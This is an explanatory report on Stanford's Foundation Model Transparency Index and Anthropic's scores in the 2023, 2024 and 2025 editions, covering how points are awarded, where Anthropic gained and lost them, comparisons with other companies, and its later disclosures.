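# How Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored Anthropic

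## How the Index awards a point

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they make public about their most important models. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, that is trained on broad data and has many uses. The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company earns one point or none on each. Researchers published it in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, and Anthropic scored 36, 51 and 46. The current rules date from the 2025 edition, for which the team rewrote most of the questions.

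Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, lists team members from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the MIT Media Lab and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of CRFM started the project because the companies were becoming less transparent, as Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). OpenAI, for instance, had said publicly that it would not disclose most aspects of GPT-4. Such secrecy leaves businesses unsure whether they can safely build on a model, and lawmakers have to regulate models they cannot examine. People harmed by a model may not know how to seek redress.

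The Index scores companies on the information they make public, and its makers deliberately left out good conduct. A company still earns the point if it discloses that it pays its workers less than a living wage or uses a great deal of energy in training. Bommasani reasoned that the facts must be public before a regulator or lawmaker can decide what needs to change.

### The 100 questions

The indicators fall into three domains, which range from the resources used to build a model to the people who use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the paper behind the latest edition, divides each domain into subdomains.

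| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains and their number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: what goes into building the model | 34 | Data acquisition 12, data processing 3, data properties 5, compute 9, methods 3, other resources 2 |
| Model: the model itself and its release | 30 | Model information 4, model access 4, capabilities 4, risks 5, model mitigations 5, release 8 |
| Downstream: the model's use and effects | 36 | Usage data 5, impact 7, post-deployment monitoring 7, model behavior policy 4, downstream mitigations 5, acceptable use policy 5, accountability 3 |

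(Compute means the computing hardware and the amount of calculation that go into a model. Mitigations are measures against its risks.)

A company's total is the unweighted sum of its points, so a subject's weight depends on how many questions the team wrote about it. Data acquisition is worth up to twelve points, while accountability, which covers oversight bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments, is worth up to three.

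Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what suffices and a sample answer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists these for each of the 100 indicators, along with Anthropic's disclosure, the score and the team's reason for it. One indicator covers quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it costs less to run. The company must disclose the quantization of the model it serves through its top five distribution channels, giving the precision for each channel. In the one-line sample answer, an imaginary company reports 16-bit precision on all of them. Anthropic called the information proprietary, and the team gave it a zero on this indicator.

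### From 23 companies to 13 scores

In late April 2025, after outside reviewers and an advisory board had reviewed the new indicators, the team asked 23 companies for a transparency report, a document that responds to each indicator. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team scored six others without such a report because of their importance to the field: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It included Anthropic and xAI for their position at the technical frontier. The team did not score the other ten companies. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined, and one company said its team was too busy to write a report.

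The team scores each company on one flagship model, which it picks by considering the resources behind the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Anthropic's was Claude 4, which consists of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025.

The next step was to gather information. The seven participating companies had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request, and could include facts they had never published. The Index team wrote the reports for the other six from company websites, code repositories, model documentation, research papers and regulatory filings (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Anthropic had written its own report in 2024.

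A company's score seems to depend a good deal on who writes its report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Some of this gap comes from the method. Wan and colleagues found that on 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored at all, and an outsider is unlikely to find, for example, an internal organization chart. But the two groups also differ in how open they are. On six indicators where a company can only earn the point by releasing something anyone could find, such as model weights or a change log, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5. Anthropic scored 46, the highest of the six companies whose reports the Index team wrote. It is hard to say how many points it lost by not writing its own report, since it had a later chance to recover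 some.

The team also searched with an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, which they built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches, restricted to official company sites, and read the PDF files it found. For Anthropic, it found additional information on 13 indicators and missed information that the human searchers had found on 9. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so team members reviewed every finding.

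The results give little sign that the agent, which used Anthropic's model, favored Anthropic when looking for disclosures. Its count for Anthropic, 13, equals the average across the six companies, and it found more for Mistral (17) and Alibaba (16). The agent's instructions asked it to score each indicator, but the team kept only its evidence and explanations. Wan and colleagues state that no AI system proposed or determined a published score.

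Scoring began in July. Two members of the team independently judged every company on every indicator, 1,300 cases in all, and agreed in 89.4% of them. They settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people handing out points at random, at the Index's average rate, would agree about half the time, so this is a respectable figure. It still means that for a typical company there were ten or eleven indicators on which two people who knew the rules well first came to different answers. I̶t̶ ̶w̶o̶u̶l̶d̶

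 be unwise to make much of a gap of two or three points between companies.

In August and September came the response phase. Each company received its scored report and had a week to reply, and many of the replies grew into long email exchanges and online meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and their totals rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. Since the average final score was 40.69, nearly a quarter of the typical company's points arrived at this stage, mostly through argument and fresh disclosure. (A few changes came from the team making its own standards more consistent.)

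Anthropic took part in this phase at length, and its staff's arguments appear throughout the finished report. On one indicator they wrote, "We think we should receive this point." On another, about how many outsiders get special access to the model, they objected that the number of early-access customers does not show how responsible the company is. That may well be true, but the Index does not try to measure responsibility. Wan and colleagues acknowledge Anthropic's extensive engagement and say it is unclear whether the company put more or less effort into transparency than the year before.

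The team then finalized the scores, sent the reports back to the companies for a last check and released the edition in December 2025. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, is dated December 9.

The authors declare several interests. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then, Klyman did no further work, and Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions independently. Bommasani was one of the 13 experts who wrote the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic has signed. The two Stanford institutes have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer at 95. No author declares a past or present job at Anthropic.

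### Three of Anthropic's results

A bug bounty rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic runs one on the platform HackerOne for flaws in the safeguards against misuse of its models, and it told the team that the program covers Claude Opus 4. Anthropic got no point because the program's terms are not public. Under the notes, a company has to publish which flaws are in scope, which are not, how to submit a report and any rewards. OpenAI published such details and got the point.

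Oddly, under the same notes, a company also earns the point if it says it has no AI bug bounty. A company without a program could therefore score higher than Anthropic on this indicator just by saying so. This makes some sense if the aim is to inform, because a researcher learns more from a clear statement that there is no bounty than from hearing of one with unpublished terms.

The Index gives no half points, so an incomplete answer usually earns nothing. To earn the point for "basic model properties", a company must disclose the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. Anthropic disclosed only the inputs and outputs and scored zero, the same as a company that disclosed nothing. Its staff asked the Index team to split the indicator so that the score would show what Anthropic does share. Anthropic also got no point for pre-deployment risk evaluation. It named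 outside organizations that tested Claude 4 before release, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but did not disclose the terms of their engagement. An incomplete answer can earn a point where the notes allow it. For example, they allow a clear but possibly incomplete account of a model's capability evaluations, and Anthropic earned that point.

A company earns the point for model dependencies by disclosing which other models it built its own from. This matters because developers often start from an existing model or train a new one on an older one's outputs. Anthropic answered that it develops Claude independently rather than deriving it from "other frontier models", and Stanford CRFM gave it the point. The report cites no public document for the statement, which suggests that Anthropic supplied it during the response phase. The team took the statement to mean that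 Claude does not derive from *any* model, which is slightly broader than Anthropic's wording.

On many other indicators, too, a company can earn the point by saying plainly that it does not do something. Anthropic earned the point on detecting machine-generated content because the team took a passage on Anthropic's website as an acknowledgment that the company does not watermark Claude's text. A reply such as "this is proprietary" generally scores zero because it does not tell the public what the company does. The notes make exceptions for some facts that a contract forbids a company to reveal, or that only a supplier knows. A "no" does not always earn the point. The open-weights indicator, for example, requires a company to release its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

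The point for safe harbor is the one most likely to mislead. Safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against outsiders who test a company's systems in good faith. According to the notes, it should cover flaws in AI models as well as ordinary software vulnerabilities, and it should rest on standards of conduct rather than the company's sole discretion. Anthropic's policy instead excludes model testing and content issues, and it protects researchers whose good faith Anthropic accepts "in our sole determination". But under the notes, a company also earns the point by clearly describing its policy "or lack thereof", and Anthropic states the exclusion openly. It therefore scores 1 for safe harbor, even though the policy doesn't protect a researcher who tries to make Claude produce dangerous content.

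## Anthropic's scores in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and how to compare them

Anthropic gained 15 points between the 2023 and 2024 editions and lost 5 between 2024 and 2025. Its rank moved in the opposite direction, falling to tenth in 2024 and rising to fourth in 2025.

| Edition | Model scored | Anthropic's score | Average score | Anthropic's rank | Who compiled Anthropic's disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
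| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 36 | 37 | 6th of 10 | Index team |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 | 51 | 58 | 10th of 14 | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | Claude 4 | 46 | 40.69 | 4th of 13 | Index team |

Anthropic's correct total for 2025 is 46, although Wan and colleagues give it as 43 in one sentence of the 2025 paper. In the same sentence they give Meta 28, but Meta has 31 elsewhere in the paper. Both lower numbers look like leftovers from an earlier round of scoring. The item-by-item report also lists 46 for Anthropic, and the published average confirms it, because the 13 totals add up to 529, and so average 40.69, only if Anthropic has 46 and Meta has 31.

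The 2025 average is a little misleading because IBM's 95 pulls it up. Anthropic scored 46, about 5 points above the average but 11 above the median, which was OpenAI's 35. Anthropic earned 3 points in the upstream domain, 17 in the model domain and 26 in the downstream domain, against averages of 9.2, 13.8 and 17.8.

Comparing one year with another is harder, because the team changed both its questions and how it collected the answers. It used the same 100 questions in 2023 and 2024 but collected the answers differently. In 2023 and 2025 it compiled Anthropic's disclosures itself, but most of the questions were different. Both the questions and the collection method changed between 2024 and 2025, so the five-point fall is the hardest change in score to interpret.

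### The 15-point rise in 2024

For the 2023 edition, the team searched for public information on ten companies, scored what it found and let the companies dispute the results. Meta came first with 54. Anthropic was close to the average, along with Google and Cohere.

The team then asked 19 developers to write their own reports, and 14 took part, including Anthropic (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). These reports made the team less likely to overlook something a company had already published, and they let companies disclose facts they had never made public. On average, the reports contained new information on 17 indicators per company (Stanford CRFM, 2024).

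Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's improvement to these new disclosures. Every company scored in both years, including Anthropic, published something new. Across the industry, the new facts mostly concerned data labor (the paid human work behind training data), compute and usage policies. Some were easy to disclose. For instance, several companies earned points by stating that they used no human labor to create training data.

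Anthropic's 15-point gain thus probably comes from both newly released facts and older ones that the team had not found or credited in 2023. The average of 17 can't be used to work out how much of Anthropic's gain came from each, because companies differed widely. For three of the 14, new information accounted for about half of all their points. The new facts still benefit the public, even if the Index prompted the companies to release them.

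### The five-point fall in 2025

Stanford CRFM said in 2023 that it would adjust the indicators in later editions as the field changed. In the 2025 edition, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only 9 stayed the same. The team derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

Some of the revised questions are stricter. In 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. The team later decided this was too easy, because a company could say that a language model was capable of "text generation". The 2025 version requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimized for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Anthropic scored zero on this question, but the team acknowledged that it describes Claude's capabilities in several ways, so it would very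 likely have earned the point under the old wording.

Merging questions had a similar effect. The "basic model properties" indicator, on which Anthropic scored zero, replaced five questions from 2024. Under those questions, Anthropic would have earned two points for disclosing Claude's inputs and outputs.

But the revision also gave Anthropic new ways to earn points. One new indicator covers which agent protocols a model supports. These are the standards AI agents use to exchange information with tools and each other. Anthropic earned the point by naming the Model Context Protocol, which it created. Three subdomains were completely new in 2025: accountability, post-deployment monitoring and "other resources", which covers staffing and cost. Anthropic earned points on 7 of their 12 indicators, a higher rate than on the Index as a whole. It is therefore hard to know whether the new indicators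 lowered Anthropic's overall score.

It is just as hard to estimate how much Anthropic's score was affected by the change in who wrote its report. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own in 2025 averaged about twice as many points as the others, though only part of that gap came from the difference in method. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18, but it had also switched from a model with open weights to a closed one.

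Anthropic probably lost much less than that twofold gap suggests, because it answered many of the questions anyway during the response phase. On 27 indicators, it said the information is proprietary, and on four more it said it cannot disclose the information. Those 31 indicators account for more than half of the 54 points it missed, and writing its own report would hardly have changed those answers. It might have earned some of the other 23 points, because a company that writes its own report has several more weeks to gather facts from different teams and get them approved for release. Anthropic might have used that time to publish the terms of its bug bounty, for example.

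The fairest comparison would use only the nine unchanged questions. Wan and colleagues examined how companies' answers to these had changed, but their paper has no table of each company's scores on them. Their table of companies that disclosed less than before has five examples, none from Anthropic.

A rough comparison is possible with Anthropic's 2024 report and the one that Stanford CRFM published in 2025. At least four questions have the same wording in both:

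| Question | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and type of training hardware | 0 | 0 |
| Stages of model development | 0 | 0 |
| Objectives of each stage | 1 | 0 |
| Usage by country | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic lost the point on objectives after replying that each stage has numerous objectives and that it does not list them all. It gained the point on usage by country through its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. On two other questions, which are nearly the same in both years, Anthropic kept its point for describing what its models may and may not do but lost its point on who owns the hardware it trains on. It had announced partnerships with both Google and Amazon, but the team could not tell which of them provided the computing for Claude 4. Anthropic's total on these six questions fell from three points to two. The sample is too small to settle anything, but it shows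 no general decline in transparency.

The fall also looks ordinary compared with other companies'. Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025, and their average dropped about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2, while Anthropic's score dropped 5. The much larger fall in the published average, from 58 to 40.69, is due in large part to changes in which companies took part. The top scorer of 2024, with 85 points, was absent in 2025, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

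The scoring is also somewhat noisy. In 2024, the two people scoring each indicator initially disagreed in almost 15% of cases. Together, these problems make the five-point fall weak evidence that Anthropic became more secretive. It is equally weak evidence that nothing changed, because Anthropic lost two points on questions that stayed the same or nearly the same.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the team aligned its 2025 indicators with the official template for that summary. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to raise transparency scores from the 2026 edition onward, so it may explain much of any improvement in Anthropic's training data score.

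### Anthropic and the other long-scored companies

Six companies have a score in every edition from 2023 to 2025. Comparing only these six avoids the effect of companies joining or leaving the index, but not the effect of changes in the questions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
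| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of the six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

Anthropic rose from fourth of the six companies in 2023 to third in 2024 and second in 2025. (Stanford CRFM's summary of the 2025 results seems to place Anthropic fifth in 2023, behind AI21 Labs, but Anthropic scored 36 that year and AI21 Labs scored 25.) The rise had more to do with the other companies' scores than with Anthropic's. All six lost points in 2025, and Meta and OpenAI, which had led in 2023, lost the most. Anthropic was the only one of the six that did not write its own report in 2025, so the difference in method is unlikely to have worked in its favor.

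The closest comparison is with OpenAI. Wan and colleagues calculated, for each pair of companies, the share of indicators on which both got the same score, one or zero. For Anthropic and OpenAI it was 0.85, or 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic finished 11 points ahead, so of the 15 indicators on which they differed, only Anthropic must have scored on 13 and only OpenAI on 2. Both companies scored on 33 indicators, and neither scored on 52.

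OpenAI's two extra points were for its bug bounty and for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic explains how users can delete their chats, but not how soon a deletion affects the data used to train its models. Anthropic earned every other point that OpenAI did.

Anthropic scored two points higher than the other company on each of several subjects, including outside access to the model, usage data and usage policy. The two companies had equal scores on risks (3 of 5) and on the measures they build into their models to reduce those risks (4 of 5), so Anthropic's lead does not come from disclosing more about safety testing.

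Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also recent. Anthropic trailed by 12 points in 2023 and led by 2 in 2024. Its lead grew to 11 in 2025 because OpenAI's score fell by 14 points while Anthropic's fell by 5. OpenAI's score fell partly because it disclosed less. For example, it named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. A few close scoring decisions could not explain an 11-point lead, but the lead covers only the subjects on the Index's list. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic on some matters outside that list, such as how its deployed models affect users' mental health.

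Anthropic's other close peers are the large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. The 2025 edition covered five of its members, which all scored between 31 and 46. Anthropic scored higher than the other four, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

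The three companies above Anthropic sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions about how a supplier built its model. AI21 Labs and IBM also release their models' weights, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Writer scored 72 even though it doesn't release its weights. Of the eight companies with closed flagship models, Anthropic came second, 26 points behind Writer.

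## Where Anthropic loses points: training data, data labor, compute and downstream impact

Anthropic missed 54 points in 2025, and 31 of them were in the upstream domain.

| Domain | Points missed | Where Anthropic missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 31 of 34 | Data acquisition 9, data processing 3, data properties 5, compute 9, methods 3, other resources 2 |
| Model | 13 of 30 | Model information 3, model access 2, capabilities 3, risks 2, model mitigations 1, release 2 |
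| Downstream | 10 of 36 | Usage data 2, impact 5, post-deployment monitoring 3 |

The median company scored 6 on the upstream indicators, so Anthropic's 3 is low even for a secretive industry. Anthropic scored 43 on the other 66 indicators, well above the average of 31.6.

Anthropic lost 17 points on training data and 9 on compute. Almost half of the points it missed therefore come from two broad decisions, to say little about its data and to say little about its hardware.

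### Training data and data labor

All three of Anthropic's upstream points are for explaining how it gets its data. It earned one by listing its methods in the system card for Claude 4: crawling the public web, obtaining non-public data from other companies, paying people to produce data, using chats from users who agreed to it, and generating data internally. It earned another by naming its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and explaining how website owners can keep it out. The last was for telling users that their chats may go into training, through notices in the app and a privacy page. (These notices explain how to opt out, while the system card describes users who had opted in. They may belong to a newer policy than the one under which Anthropic trained Claude 4.)

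The public therefore knows what kinds of data went into Claude 4, but not which data or how much. To earn the points on sources, a company must name its five largest for each kind of data. Anthropic named none of its public datasets or licensors, and the Index team could not tell which products its user data came from. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM disclosed whom it licenses data from. Anthropic also scored zero on all five questions about the data's properties, as did seven other companies. Those questions cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether anyone could reassemble it.

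Anthropic lost a point on data processing partly because the indicator requires a full list of methods, and the system card left open whether its list was complete. The card mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification" (deduplication means removing repeated material). The team also considered some of the terms too broad.

Anthropic came closer to earning the point for data labor practices, which requires a company to disclose what its data workers earn, which countries most of them work in and what protections they have. Anthropic hires these workers through outside platforms to compare Claude's answers, test its safety and try to make it misbehave. It has published wellbeing standards for the vendors, and its contract requires them to meet the minimum expectations. The team acknowledged that this was significant information about protections.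 But Anthropic did not name the countries or give pay rates, saying only that it works with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation".

On two other questions, Anthropic had published relevant material but had not confirmed that it applied to Claude 4. Its earlier research included instructions for the people who rate a model's answers, and its past writings described the stages of training. Stanford CRFM found it unclear whether the instructions were still in use or whether the descriptions fit the new model. Updating these documents might have earned Anthropic one or both points and would have revealed little new information.

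### Compute

Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute indicators. Eight of them cover the compute used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the training time, the hardware, the energy, the carbon emissions, the water, and how the company divides its compute among teams. Anthropic answered all eight with the same sentence about proprietary information.

Anthropic came closer to earning a point on the ninth, which requires a company to name its compute provider. It cited its partnerships with Google and Amazon, and it had said it would train its largest models on Amazon's Trainium chips. A company with several providers can earn the point by making a reasonable effort to describe how the hardware was divided among them, but Anthropic called that division confidential and got no point.

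Nine of the 13 companies earned this point, but six of those are established technology firms that train on their own hardware, so they could answer without revealing anything about a supplier. Anthropic looks less unusual among the seven startups, of which only AI21 Labs, DeepSeek and Writer earned the point. The other three that missed it, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI, also scored zero on compute as a whole.

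Anthropic's silence on environmental effects is even more typical. According to Stanford HAI, it is one of ten companies that disclose nothing about the energy, carbon or water used to build their models. Wan and colleagues also observe that the companies thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it, so the public knows least about the training runs that probably have the largest environmental impact.

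### Who uses Claude, and for what

Half of the points Anthropic missed in the downstream domain were on impact, a set of seven questions about who uses the model and with what results.

| Question | Anthropic's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own main products using the model | Claude.ai, Claude Code and the API, which lets developers build on Claude | 1 |
| Benefits of the model | Customer case studies, one with measured results | 1 |
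| Top five outside products using the model | More than 50 customer case studies, with no ranking | 0 |
| Monthly users of its own products | "We cannot disclose this information" | 0 |
| Consumer and enterprise shares of usage | The same reply | 0 |
| Top five enterprise customers | The same reply | 0 |
| Five largest government contracts | The same reply, with links to announcements | 0 |

Anthropic's point for benefits rests on a case study of Rising Academies, which offers students in several African countries a tutor called Rori. According to the case study, learning outcomes improved by 0.3 standard deviations, the equivalent of an extra year of learning. Any quantitative assessment earns this point, including a single favorable example from a company's own customer page, though such an example provides little evidence about Claude's overall effect on society.

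Anthropic scored 2 of 7, which matches the industry average of 29%. IBM and Writer each scored 6, but part of their lead may come from knowing less about their customers. On some of these questions, a company can earn the point by stating that it has no access to the figures, and Wan and colleagues report that both companies lack some information about how customers use their models. Anthropic could not plausibly claim the same, because it runs a popular chatbot and sells access to Claude directly.

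Anthropic's refusal to list its largest government contracts is harder to explain by confidentiality alone, because the index's rules already let a company leave out any contract whose existence it has agreed to keep secret. Anthropic had also publicly announced that it was offering Claude to all three branches of the US government.

Anthropic lost two points on usage data, for not disclosing how many queries Claude receives and for an incomplete policy on deleting data. It lost the last three points on post-deployment monitoring, including one for its bug bounty. It publishes reports on people who misuse Claude, but no policy on when it will make such cases public. It also collects user feedback, but told the index team it could not provide a summary.

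### The model itself

Two of the 13 zeros in the model domain concern Claude's architecture. Another is for not releasing Claude's weights; seven other companies also keep theirs private. Four more concern whether outsiders can check Anthropic's test results.

One of these four requires companies to disclose train-test overlap, which is how much of a test's content was already in the training data. High overlap can inflate a model's score. No company disclosed its overlap. The other three require the code and prompts needed to repeat a company's tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic replied that it uses standard public benchmarks for capabilities, but it had added its own instructions to the prompt on at least one of them and had not published the exact setup.

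Anthropic gave better reasons for withholding some of its risk tests. It said the tests contain dangerous information and could end up in training data if published. Only IBM earned the point for reproducible risk tests, which requires a company to release everything needed to reproduce *all* of them. IBM tests for harms such as discrimination, deception and leaks of personal data, and those tests are presumably safer to publish than Anthropic's on biological weapons. A developer that tests for the most dangerous abilities may therefore have good reason to give up this point.

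### Anthropic's reasons for withholding information

Wan and colleagues counted 27 indicators, 22 of them upstream, on which Anthropic replied that the information is proprietary and that keeping it private protects the company's competitive position and intellectual property. By comparison, Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30.

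Google made the stronger case for secrecy because it explained the harm. It argued that the amount of training compute, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could let rivals or attackers work out how it builds its models. This argument also applies to some figures that look harmless, such as energy use, carbon emissions and water use. In the Index's sample answers, an imaginary company estimates its energy use from its training compute, then uses that to estimate its emissions and water use. A rival could work backwards from these figures to the training compute, though only roughly, because the Index asks for just one significant figure.

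Wan and colleagues accept that companies have incentives to withhold information, including competition over compute and copyright lawsuits over training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit. Legal risk could explain part of why it discloses so little about its data, though it did not mention this to the Index team. The researchers' main reply is that these incentives cannot be decisive, since IBM faces the same market and earned all 34 upstream points. They conclude that companies largely choose how open to be about how they build their models.

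IBM's example shows that full disclosure is possible, but a company at the technical frontier, such as Anthropic, probably has more to lose by describing its methods. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it already releases its flagship model's weights. DeepSeek is a better comparison because it is a leading developer with a well-known reasoning model. It earned four of the nine compute points, including those for training hardware and training time, which makes it harder to believe that commercial necessity explains all nine of Anthropic's zeros.

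The proprietary argument is also weaker for some questions than for others. One is whether any independent party has direct access to the training data. Anthropic could let an auditor inspect the data in confidence and publish only the auditor's name. Another is what Anthropic pays for licensed data. A company earns that point if it says a contract forbids it to answer, but Anthropic cited only its own interests.

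Anthropic said it withheld its organization chart because its teams change constantly and a chart could endanger employees who work on sensitive parts of the model. That risk may be real, but the sample answer lists only job titles and the number of people in each group. AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer all disclosed their charts. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can describe their protections against model theft with little or no loss of security. Anthropic earned the point for describing its protections, so it evidently accepts that some security information is safe to publish.

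Anthropic also doubted that some of the questions matter. It wrote that naming its data licensors would not necessarily make its development more responsible, and that it was unclear how a list of outside products relates to AI safety. Both objections have some merit, but safety is only one reason to want transparency. An author may want to know who licensed their work to Anthropic, and a regulator may want to know how many services would fail if Claude went down.

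Anthropic's complaint about repeated questions is more convincing. The company pointed out that two indicators cover architecture and that two of the indicators on reproducible tests overlap. In such cases, a company loses several points for a single decision.

Another objection, from one of the companies that declined to take part, was that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers. That is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers all have that focus.

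### What Anthropic has disclosed since

New laws and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public have since led it to disclose more. These disclosures don't change its 2025 score, but some cover the same subjects.

California's AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026. The law calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). According to Plainstamp's unofficial guide, *California AB 2013*, the law sets out 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Anthropic has posted its documentation, which the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes as more structured than OpenAI's short summary.

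This documentation is most relevant to the indicators on data sources, data processing and data size, but it could still fall short of them. The law allows a company to give the number of data points in general ranges, while the Index requires a figure to one significant digit for each type of data, such as text or images. A company could also describe its sources in general terms without naming the five largest.

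The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court, partly on the ground that it would expose trade secrets. The encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* cites commentators at the Institute for Law & AI who think that compliance by OpenAI and Anthropic weakens this claim, because it suggests that a company can obey the law without revealing anything commercially sensitive. If they are right, Anthropic can disclose more about its data than it told the Index, but its documentation under the law probably leaves out the details the Index asks for.

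The Substack newsletter modelrepublic questioned how much care went into Anthropic's training data disclosure. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, it used an AI-text detector to argue that a model had written the whole document, and noted that the PDF's title still began with "DRAFT". The "DRAFT" label is a better reason to doubt that anyone checked the document closely, because detectors can be wrong and AI-written text can be accurate.

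The European Union's requirement for a public summary of training data took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. A completed summary would be relevant to most of the indicators on data acquisition.

Anthropic's *model training notice*, a privacy document, covers some of the same topics as the indicators on training stages and their objectives. It says that human reviewers judge several answers to the same prompt for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and that further fine-tuning gives the model examples of good answers. To satisfy the indicators, Anthropic would still have to confirm that this description is complete and applies to the model being scored.

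Investors need some of the facts about customers and suppliers that Anthropic would not give the Index. On October 26, 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies submit before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed billions of dollars to cloud computing while its customers can leave at any time.

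An earlier draft had leaked in September. The Chinese-language article 程 (2026), *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, drawing on Reuters, reported that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, which would be about $550 million each in 2025. Some investors had guessed they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. These figures are relevant to the indicator on enterprise customers, but that indicator requires the names of the top five, and the draft named none. The indicator on consumer and enterprise usage may be easier to satisfy through financial reporting, because a company can answer it with a revenue split.

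The draft also listed at least $518 billion in infrastructure commitments over the next decade. These commitments show how much Anthropic expects to spend on future computing, but they do not identify whose hardware trained a particular model, which is the information needed for the compute provider indicator. A stock market listing also does not necessarily make a company more open about compute. Excluding the compute provider indicator, the established technology firms in the Index, most of them publicly traded, earned 18.8% of the compute points, while the startups earned 21.4%.

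## Where Anthropic gains points, and what the Transparency Hub added

Anthropic earned 43 of its 46 points in 2025 for describing its finished models, how it releases them and how people may use them. The table lists the main evidence for those points, from Stanford CRFM's report.

| Subdomain | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model behavior policy | 4 of 4 | Claude's constitution (its guiding principles), system prompts |
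| Acceptable use policy | 5 of 5 | Usage policy, terms of service, ban figures |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 of 5 | System card, guides for developers and businesses |
| Accountability | 3 of 3 | Governance documents, list of voluntary commitments |
| Model mitigations | 4 of 5 | System card, report on security and safeguards |
| Release | 6 of 8 | Developer documentation, risk thresholds |
| Risks | 3 of 5 | System card |
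| Usage data | 3 of 5 | Anthropic Economic Index, list of distribution channels |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 4 of 7 | Disclosure policy, testing with governments |
| Model access | 2 of 4 | Free credits for researchers, supported agent protocol |
| Impact | 2 of 7 | List of main products, a customer case study |
| Model information | 1 of 4 | Statement on model dependencies |
| Capabilities | 1 of 4 | Benchmark results |

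IBM scored 49 points higher than Anthropic, with 31 of those points in the upstream domain, 11 in the model domain and only 7 in the downstream domain.

### Rules for Claude and its users

Anthropic earned all 17 points for its model behavior policy, usage policy, downstream mitigations and accountability. Some of these disclosures are detailed. For example, Anthropic publishes the full system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts, for its chat app. The prompt is well over a thousand words long and includes an instruction not to write malicious code even if the user seems to have a good reason.

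Anthropic also lets users see the reasoning that Claude 4 writes before it answers. In about 5% of cases, a smaller model summarizes the longest passages. For developers, Anthropic publishes advice on preventing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and guidelines for products that serve minors.

Anthropic also publishes its usage policy, but states there that it may agree on different restrictions with some government customers. It does not disclose its largest government contracts, so outsiders can't tell which rules those customers follow.

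On accountability, Anthropic earned the oversight point for its Long-Term Benefit Trust and for having an executive who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

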